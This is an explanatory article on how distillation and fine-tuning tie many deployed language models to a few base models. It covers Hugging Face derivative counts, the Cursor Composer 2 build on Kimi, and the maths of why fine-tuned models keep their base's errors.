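# Model monoculture from distillation and fine-tuning: why many deployed models can still be a single lineage

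## What does it mean for many models to be one lineage?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Those probabilities depend on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Many companies sell products that run on language models under their own names, but far fewer have trained a model from scratch, because that takes an enormous amount of computing. It is much cheaper to alter someone else's model, or to train a model on text that someone else's model generated.

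Models connected by distillation or fine-tuning belong to one lineage. Lineages matter because products with a common ancestor may share gaps and make the same mistakes. Agreement between two such products is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between unrelated ones. How much weaker depends on what passes from one model to the next, so it helps to know how developers make models.

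### How developers make one model from another

The first stage is pretraining. The developer sets the weights to random values and runs the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and shifts the weights so as to raise it. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, training lowers

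$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A base model is one that developers train from scratch on a large body of data and then use to make other models. It can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it is as likely to respond to a question with more questions as with an answer.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. In its simplest form, the arithmetic is the same as above, but the text consists of examples of the wanted behaviour. In preference training, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which one a judge preferred, and makes the preferred one more probable. The judge may be a person or another model, in which case that model's outputs have already entered the training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts,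 and the update favours those that scored well.

Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, went through several of these stages. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it started from Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, added a short round of fine-tuning on example tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Moonshot had itself made Kimi K2.5 from an older text-only model, Kimi K2-Base, by adding a component that processes images and pretraining on another 15 trillion tokens of images and text, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. K2-Base is therefore the root model, and Composer 2 is something like its grandchild, although Cursor calls K2.5 its base model.

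Cursor's reinforcement learning updated every weight, which makes it full fine-tuning. A low-rank adapter instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The adapted model replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and an adapter of rank 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which lowers the cost of training. Anyone who has the base model can then switch the adapter on and off.

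Two other operations need little or no training. Quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits, so the model fits on smaller hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and usually works only if the parents have the same architecture and a common base. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees from the records of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counting fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges as offspring. IBM's Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children in their data, and thirteen of these are quantized copies of it. Because a merged model has several parents, the full family structure is a network, and only parts of it are trees.

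### Inheriting weights and inheriting outputs

In all the operations so far, the new model starts from the old one's weights. Distillation does not have to use them. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher.

With access to the probabilities, the student has a detailed target at every position. leerob, in *Distillation*, gives the example of a sentence for which the teacher puts 38% on "pass", 27% on "drive" and 18% on "shoot". The runners-up carry information, since they show which wrong answers the teacher counts as nearly right. Training then lowers the distance between the two distributions, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence

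$$\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This needs a view of the teacher's internals, and it is easiest if both models cut text into the same tokens.

Distillation from text requires much less access to the teacher. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the replies, and trains the student on them. At each position the student gets only the chosen word, not the probabilities behind it. On average this still pushes the student towards the teacher's distribution, provided the service samples words from the teacher's unmodified probabilities, but the signal is noisier and the student needs more examples. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that a company distilling its own model or an openly licensed one can use the probabilities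 or the hidden states (the model's intermediate calculations), while an outsider copying a closed model often has only the outputs.

A fine-tuned model therefore starts as an exact copy of its parent, including its behavior on subjects the fine-tuning won't cover, and keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. A student with its own base starts with its own weights and gaps, and moves towards the teacher through the prompts the developer chose, so it may inherit only some of the teacher's outputs. Inheriting weights probably makes models more closely related than inheriting outputs does, but this is a guess based on the mechanism and has to be checked against the measurements.

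A model can descend from one model's weights and another's outputs. According to Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models without permission. If the accusation is right, and if Claude text went into the Kimi models that Composer 2 was built from, then Composer 2 inherits Kimi's weights and descends indirectly from Claude's outputs. Training on outputs may leave no record outside the company that did it, whereas inherited weights leave a trace in the model file.

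Models can resemble each other without sharing a lineage. If two laboratories pretrain from scratch on much the same web pages, with much the same architecture, neither model descends from the other, but they may well make similar mistakes.

### A small family tree

Suppose a laboratory pretrains a base model and publishes the weights under the name Alder. One firm fine-tunes Alder to be a brisk office assistant and sells it as Birch. A competing firm fine-tunes Alder on different examples, gives it a warmer manner, and sells it as Cedar. A third firm avoids Alder and pretrains its own base model, but then buys several hundred thousand of Cedar's answers, trains its model on them, and sells the result as Dogwood.

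A customer sees three products from three competing firms, but the products run on two separately pretrained sets of weights, Alder's and Dogwood's. If training on another model's outputs counts as descent, all three products belong to one lineage.

Suppose the customer asks all three products yes-or-no questions and treats a unanimous answer as confirmed. Each product is wrong on 10% of questions (the figures are invented). If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on one question in a thousand. Suppose instead that half of Birch's and Cedar's errors come from gaps in Alder that neither firm repaired, so the two are certain to fail together on 5% of questions, while their other errors and all of Dogwood's are independent. All three would then be wrong together on about five questions in a thousand. If Dogwood has also picked up those gaps from Cedar's answers, the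 figure rises to about fifty in a thousand. The customer would then confirm wrong answers fifty times as often as with independent errors, even though each product is still wrong on only 10% of questions.

Three unrelated models can also all fail on the same fifty questions in a thousand. This happens if 5% of the questions are so hard, or so misleading, that any model of this quality gets them wrong. The customer therefore cannot tell from the number of joint failures whether the models share a lineage.

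Real product names are no better a guide than these. Airbnb runs its assistant for guests and hosts on a customised version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. Qwen is open-weight, meaning that Alibaba publishes the weights for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track. (How many models go back to how few bases is the subject of the next section.)

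Cursor confirmed that Composer was built on Kimi after users spotted references to Kimi and asked about it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) cites Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That share may be a fair measure of effort, but it is a poor measure of how closely the models are related. Cursor spent the other three quarters on code, and the split doesn't show how many of Kimi's errors survive, on code or on anything else. A company can also move to a new lineage. Composer 2.5 kept the Kimi base, but in June 2026 Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor's next model would be pretrained from scratch.

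### Monoculture and the component-sharing hypothesis

The general worry about monoculture predates current products. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, took the term from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. They defined algorithmic monoculture as a state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm", and proved that it can lower the average quality of decisions even if the algorithm is the most accurate one available and there is no unexpected shock.

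That definition covers customers who all use Birch, but it leaves out Cedar's customers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened it to include systems built in similar ways. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if different decision-makers deploy systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, those systems will tend to fail the same people. Their standard example is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because the employers' screening systems share the same components.

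To test this they needed a measure that does not simply punish inaccurate systems. They took the share of people whom all the systems fail and divided it by the share one would expect from the separate failure rates:

$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all systems fail the same person}]}{\prod_i \Pr[\text{system } i \text{ fails}]}.$$

An $H$ of 1 means that the models fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the invented family tree, $H$ rises from 1 to about 5, then to about 50.

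Bommasani and colleagues' results for shared data mostly support the hypothesis. They trained small classifiers on credit and census records, and compared classifiers that had the same training examples with classifiers that had different examples from the same source. Using the same examples usually gave a higher $H$, but the error rates were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

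The results for sharing a base model were less consistent. For images, the researchers built one classifier to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. Pairs trained from scratch overlapped most in their failures, although the researchers had expected them to overlap less than pairs built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. They conjectured that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, and that CLIP's much broader training reduced this effect. For text, they started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and varied how much of it fine-tuning could change. As they had predicted, keeping all of it fixed and training only a final layer produced the most overlap. But full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced about as much overlap as a method that leaves 99.92% of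 the weights unchanged. The share of weights two models have in common is therefore probably the wrong measure of how much their failures will overlap.

These experiments are modest, and they differ from the case of Birch and Cedar in an important way. Each classifier in a set had a different task, so the experiments did not test two descendants of one base on the same question. The comparison with training from scratch also doesn't isolate the effect of a common base, because the pairs without one still shared all their training data. The experiments do show that a common base does not guarantee a higher $H$, and that the method of adaptation matters.

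For someone relying on several models, monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same model, or models whose outputs are strongly correlated. Lineage concerns where models came from, so either could occur without the other. Fine-tuning might change two descendants of one base model so much that their errors hardly overlap, and two competent but otherwise unrelated models might fail on the same questions.

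There is good evidence that the latter happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and on another set of questions, so did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also agreed more with each other, even across companies and architectures. A high rate of agreement between Birch and Cedar would therefore prove little about Alder. The question is how much common descent adds to the correlation between the outputs of any two competent models.

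## How many models in use descend from a few base models?

Most public knowledge of model ancestry comes from Hugging Face, because the site lets people name the parent of any model they upload. By the end of November 2026, it held more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn review. Researchers can use the parent tags to draw family trees and count descendants. But the tags cover only what uploaders choose to declare, and closed models such as Claude are not on the site.

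### Wide, shallow family trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the base model and 146 descendants, spread over five generations. Only two of the base model's eighteen children have descendants. Both are fine-tunes, and one has far more descendants than the other. Much of the family therefore descends from IBM's model through a single intermediate model, and any quirk that intermediate model acquired could have passed to all of its descendants.

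Across the whole site the researchers counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes with the same immediate parent). These two numbers give a rough measure of concentration. The chance that two fine-tunes picked at random are siblings is

$$\frac{119{,}795{,}843}{\binom{191{,}072}{2}} \approx \frac{1}{152},$$

which is what one would see if 152 parents had produced all the fine-tunes in equal numbers. This understates the concentration among language models, since the data also include image and speech models, and since two fine-tunes with different parents may still share a grandparent. Not many do, though. Only 40,922 of the fine-tunes, about a fifth, have a parent that is itself a fine-tune. A few chains run to nearly forty generations, but the usual pattern is one base with a crowd of direct children.

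All of this evidence depends on uploaders naming the parent model. Fine-tunes with a named parent make up only about a tenth of the 1.86 million models, and nobody knows how many of the others have an undeclared parent.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how alike related models are, but they compared metadata rather than behaviour. Each model on the site has a metadata record with details such as its licence, languages and task. The researchers counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare ones, and scored two records as similar if they used the same terms in similar proportions. Relatives had much more similar records than random pairs did. More surprisingly, the records of two siblings were on average more alike than those of a parent and its child.

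Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, with children more like their parent than like each other. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the children change some trait, independently of one another. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$. Even if all the changed children take the same new value, two siblings match with probability $(1-m)^2 + m^2$, which exceeds $1-m$ only when $m$ is above one half. So on at least some traits, most of the children must be changing in the same direction. Language is a likely example, because the big base models tend to list many languages and their descendants only one or a few, usually including English. Tagging may also account for some of the effect. Every declared fine-tune carries a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks.

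None of this shows that siblings give similar answers. The licence changed in 15% of the parent–child pairs, but a new licence doesn't change a model's outputs. The finding is still a reason to check whether fine-tuners also push behaviour in a common direction, perhaps by using the same popular datasets. If they do, siblings could share errors that their base never made.

### Which families the descendants belong to

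The best figures on new language models come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and counted the fine-tunes and adapters whose listed parent was one of these. They excluded anything with five or fewer downloads, as well as files that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. The share of new derivatives based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

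If 69% of new derivatives come from Qwen, two picked at random would both come from Qwen almost half the time ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). Qwen's share may have been unusually high in February because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put the share since May 2025 at 40% or more, and at 40% the chance drops to about one in six. Most other derivatives come from Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, followed by those of many smaller laboratories. More companies published open models in 2025 than before, but Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that fine-tuning still concentrated on Qwen and those four companies' models.

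Hugging Face has also published totals, which include older derivatives and apply looser filters. Its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times Llama's alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, a rate that would bring it to about 175,000 by the end of November. 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 for the autumn.

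Alibaba's own number is much higher. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face had counted about half as many. Alibaba also runs its own platform, ModelScope, which may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from a single site.

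A breakdown by type, *hf derivatives monthly*, has slightly lower totals than the August report and is probably a few months older. These are some of its rows:

| Maker of the base | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Different bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 271 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 350 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 72 |
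| OpenAI | 16,596 | 3,592 | 12,304 | 672 | 30 |
| Microsoft | 16,501 | 4,029 | 10,815 | 1,507 | 240 |

Meta has another 14,116 under its older Facebook account. Qwen leads only because the count includes adapters and quantized copies. Google is ahead when only fine-tunes are counted. Qwen's 9,564 quantized copies add almost no variety to the available models. Adapters are harder to judge because Bommasani and colleagues found that small changes to the weights can reduce shared failures as much as large ones.

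As the last column shows, the "Qwen" brand covers 271 different bases, and a fine-tune of one inherits no weights from most of the others. Laufer and colleagues instead treat every size of a model as the root of its own family, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as unrelated. Neither convention is quite right for someone worried about shared errors. Two sizes from one release have different weights, but the same company made them at about the same time, probably from much of the same data.

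Intermediaries also make descent harder to trace. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models, many of them Qwen models. A developer who starts from one of these Qwen versions may name Unsloth as the parent, and a count that checks only the immediate parent will then miss the link to Qwen.

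### From files to use

Most of these models are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the August report, says that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and that 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. One popular model may therefore matter more to the public than a hundred thousand obscure adapters.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, weighted models by downloads for this reason. They had Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. They also discarded downloads of models more than a year old for much of the analysis, because automatic software fetches old models over and over. (One widely used program downloads a small 2022 model from Meta every time its developers test a change.) To measure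 concentration they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of downloads going to developer $i$. It equals the chance that two random downloads come from the same developer.

The index peaked in 2021, when Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads. It fell steeply once image generators brought in thousands of hobbyists, and began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with Qwen's much larger share of derivatives, because Longpre and colleagues included image, video and speech models, and the 14% appears to cover only files that the two companies uploaded themselves. Accounts that mainly convert other people's models into handier formats had more than 22%, and a converted Qwen model counts towards the account that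 converted it. Two of the ten most downloaded recent models were compressed copies of a small Llama and a small Qwen.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a test script may download the same file every night. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and found a different ranking. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31% of the text processed by OpenRouter's leading open models, and those of the phone maker Xiaomi handled 27%. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to nothing in a year. Qwen is strongest in small models that people can run and adapt themselves, whereas users of a paid service tend to pick large ones.

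The two groups of researchers disagree about how far to trust such data. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and selection of models are unrepresentative and it attracts demand for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand think all the available measures point the same way. Both groups agree that Chinese models have gained on American ones. But which family leads depends on the measure, and a claim that "most open models in use are Qwen" would need better evidence than anyone has published.

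Closed models are a much larger gap. Longpre and colleagues cite a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue which found that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If that is roughly right, family trees and download counts cover about a fifth of usage. For the rest, the public doesn't know which versions share a base, or whether a company made its cheap model by distilling its expensive one. It is reasonable to assume that two closed models from one company are related. Even for closed models from different companies, no public training record shows whether they are.

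### Products built on another company's base

Commercial products rarely appear in the trees, because a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own service has no need to upload the result. Their base models become known one case at a time. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi, and Airbnb's assistant is built on Qwen.

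Cursor confirmed its base model only after users had found references to Kimi, and a more careful company might have removed them. Two cases can't show how common the practice is, and there is no register of which base each model uses.

The pattern is easier to see among published models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. "Adaptation" here is a broad term that covers fine-tuning, quantization, conversion to another file format and adjustment to particular hardware. The chip maker AMD uploaded many converted models of this size but no original base model that large. Nvidia and two American start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI, did release original models in the same period.

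A conversion is the worst case for counting independent opinions, though. A firm that checks a Chinese model's answers against AMD's converted copy of it is asking the same model twice. A real fine-tune might at least have learned something different.

Measures of popularity also mix original base models with their derivatives. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or derived from a Chinese model. That figure covers base models from competing Chinese laboratories as well as copies and fine-tunes of them. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen have separately trained bases, so a shared Chinese origin does not imply a shared lineage.

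### Descent through outputs

The family trees also leave out teacher models, because Hugging Face's parent tags cover only inherited weights. If a company pretrains its own base model and then trains it on the outputs of a competitor's model, the result appears in the data with no parent.

Some developers disclose which models they distilled. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a set of small models with names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which identifies both the source of the starting weights (Qwen) and the source of the training text (DeepSeek's larger R1 model). A company has little reason to hide that it distilled its own model. The public record of distillation between competitors consists mainly of accusations.

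The most official of these accusations came in September 2026 from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. In a joint advisory quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), they accused Chinese AI companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to these companies using it to extract restricted capabilities from leading American models, and they describe it as a core part of China's AI strategy. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is part of the same dispute.

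These statements are not comparable to Cursor's confirmation about Kimi. Cursor was describing its own training. The agencies and Anthropic are describing what they believe other organisations did, and both have an interest in the outcome, one as guardians of American technology and the other as a competitor. The accusation may still be correct. But the owner of a teacher model can at best see who sent prompts, how many and of what kind. It can't see what happened to the replies, which might have gone into a training set, an internal comparison or the bin. Only the student's developer knows that, and if the teacher's terms of service forbid distillation, it has good reason to keep quiet. (Researchers can also look for traces of a teacher in the student itself, which a later section takes up.)

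Even proof that one model was distilled from another would not show how much it learned that way. Distillation can mean adding a few thousand of another model's answers to a fine-tuning set of millions, or training a model to learn most of its reasoning from one teacher. Developers can also train on a competitor's outputs unintentionally, because web pages now contain a lot of chatbot-written text.

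These disputes affect the count more when one teacher has many students. If three companies each pretrain a base model and then train it heavily on answers from the same closed model, a tree based on inherited weights will show three separate families, and the data will not include their shared teacher.

The borrowing may also be circular, since Hsiao says it goes in both directions between the two countries. If Claude's answers were used to train Kimi, a customer who checks Composer 2 against Claude is comparing related models, and neither company's documentation has to mention the connection.

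## Why do fine-tuned models keep the errors of their base?

A family tree shows which products share a base, but a customer also needs to know how much of the base's behaviour they keep. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base, so an error survives unless the training happens to change it, and most training has little to do with most errors.

### Small steps, mostly about something else

Training moves the weights in small steps. At each step the training program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and shifts the weights the opposite way. If $\eta$ is the step size and $L_D$ the loss on the new data, one step changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ to some other question $x$ by roughly

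$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_D \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The product on the right is large only if the new examples and the old question depend on the same weights in a similar way. Suppose Alder, the base model in the invented family, gives the wrong date for a treaty, and Birch's maker trains it on ten thousand polite emails. This training may still change Birch's answer, since all subjects share the same weights, but none of the emails mentions the treaty, so nothing in the loss favours the right date over the wrong one.

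*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether fine-tuned models keep the errors of their base. The researchers gave nearly thirty models the same questions before and after further training, and counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Several of the models were Qwen assistants that other developers had fine-tuned on small sets of worked reasoning examples. Few of these assistants' answers changed in either direction, so most of the original errors must have remained.

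A low-rank adapter restricts the change further. It adds $BAx$ to what a layer computes from its input $x$, and with rank 8, $Ax$ is a list of only eight numbers. For inputs where all eight are close to zero, the layer computes nearly what it did in the base model.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and how many weights it changes depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with their starting points. Reinforcement learning and preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) left only 6–15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of what counts as unchanged and found 36–92% for reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% for supervised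 fine-tuning. Some weights only appear unchanged because of rounding. The usual storage format keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes are lost, and most of the apparent lack of change disappeared when the researchers raised the step size. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes reinforcement learning does make have over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so the low-rank argument applies only to adapters.

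### Staying in one basin

Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the number of changed weights can't explain why its products resemble their base. The distance the weights travel is a better guide. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied this with image classifiers. They trained some from random weights and fine-tuned others from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned siblings ended up 193 units apart in weight space, and two classifiers trained from scratch 815 apart. (On chest X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 against 255.)

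They also measured the performance of mixtures of two models' weights, $(1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$, for $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. For fine-tuned siblings, performance held up at every $\lambda$. For models trained from scratch, it collapsed in the middle of the range, even if both had started from the same random weights. Researchers call such a collapse a barrier, and a region of weights without barriers a basin. The siblings also made more similar mistakes than the models trained from scratch, with fewer images that only one of the two got wrong.

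Fine-tuned models keep the errors of their base partly because pretraining fixes the arrangement of the neurons (*Model Merging*, 2026). Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so separate runs from scratch usually settle into different arrangements. Averaging the weights from those runs mixes parts that do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuning starts after the arrangement has settled.

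Later work found similar results in language models. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters for small Qwen 3.5 models on five subjects, for up to five times the optimal duration for each. The barrier between siblings grew throughout but stayed moderate, which they attributed to the adapters' low rank. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of several models. Benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed, and larger models tolerated more noise. Real fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, however, and the safe region in the direction of training was narrower when the new data differed from what the model had seen before.

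Models fine-tuned from the same base can end up in different basins, or regions of low loss. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuned language models which handle unfamiliar data differently tend to have barriers of higher loss between them. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that merging two models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning lowered their scores on school maths problems, while merging two trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning raised them. The reinforcement-learning updates were almost at right angles to each other.

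Orthogonal weight updates in sibling models are probably not evidence against inheritance. The siblings' weights are $\theta_0 + \delta_1$ and $\theta_0 + \delta_2$, where $\theta_0$ is the base. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are orthogonal, the two training runs added nothing in common, but the siblings still share $\theta_0$. We would therefore expect them to share the errors they got from the base, and the errors introduced by fine-tuning to be closer to independent.

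The argument from basins has a more serious gap. A basin is a region where the average score stays high, and two models in the same basin can both score 70% while failing on different questions. Neyshabur and colleagues compared individual mistakes, but in image classifiers. The overlap in errors between related language models has to be measured directly, which a later section covers.

### A penalty for leaving the base

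Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit charge for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\pi(y)$ the new probability. In the standard form that Zhu and colleagues give, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

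The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here from the new model to the old one, and $\beta$ sets its price. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z} \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}.$$

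Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Alder assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three possible answers to a question. Birch's maker mildly rewards the second answer. Cedar's maker rewards the first a little and the third rather more.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
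|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Birch: reward/β | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Birch: before rescaling | 0.600 | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| Birch: new probability | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Cedar: reward/β | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cedar: before rescaling | 0.733 | 0.300 | 0.165 |
| Cedar: new probability | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Although the two firms wanted different things, the first answer is still the most probable in both products. If it is wrong, and each product returns its most probable answer, both repeat Alder's mistake. If the products instead sample their answers from these probabilities, they match 44% of the time, compared with 46% for two samples from Alder. To make the second answer the most probable, a firm would have to give it a reward/β advantage over the first of more than $\ln(0.60/0.30) \approx 0.69$. For the third answer, the advantage would have to exceed $\ln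 6 \approx 1.79$.

Under the formula, an error persists only where the reward penalizes it weakly or not at all. In maths training, a checking program typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.04$, a value that *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in one of its comparisons, the right answer's factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which outweighs any ordinary preference of the base. Where two answers earn the same reward, their factors cancel, and the odds between them stay as they were in the base. The formula describes the ideal solution, but a real training run stops short of it, and a network can't set its probabilities for each question separately.

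Some current recipes weaken the penalty by moving the reference point. *Target Policy Optimization* notes that iterative versions of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, can measure the distance from the current model instead of a fixed checkpoint. If each round fully solves the problem above and its result becomes the next round's reference, the rewards add up, and the factor after $n$ rounds is $e^{nr/\beta}$. After three rounds, Birch's 0.3 becomes 0.9, and the second answer overtakes the first, by 0.51 to 0.42.

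Other recipes drop the penalty. Zhu and colleagues list DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as a method with $\beta = 0$. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets $\beta$ to zero, on the grounds that the penalty limits the exploration needed to find new ways of reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that developers adopted the penalty for rewards from a learned model of human preferences, and that it may constrain training needlessly elsewhere. But in *Target Policy Optimization*'s experiments with rare rewards, GRPO without the penalty got worse as training went on. It is unclear how many commercial models come from each kind of recipe.

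Dropping the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. Two of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were trained without it, one with PRIME and the other with SimPO. In these models, 77% and 86.5% of the weights stayed the same, well within the range for penalised models. The researchers think so few weights changed mainly because the training text was close to what the model would have written anyway.

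GRPO's own arithmetic also protects some errors. The method samples a group of attempts at each question and gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt in the group is wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every score is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. A base that gets a question right 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 92% of the time. So the errors that the base makes most consistently are the ones this training corrects most slowly, with or without a penalty.

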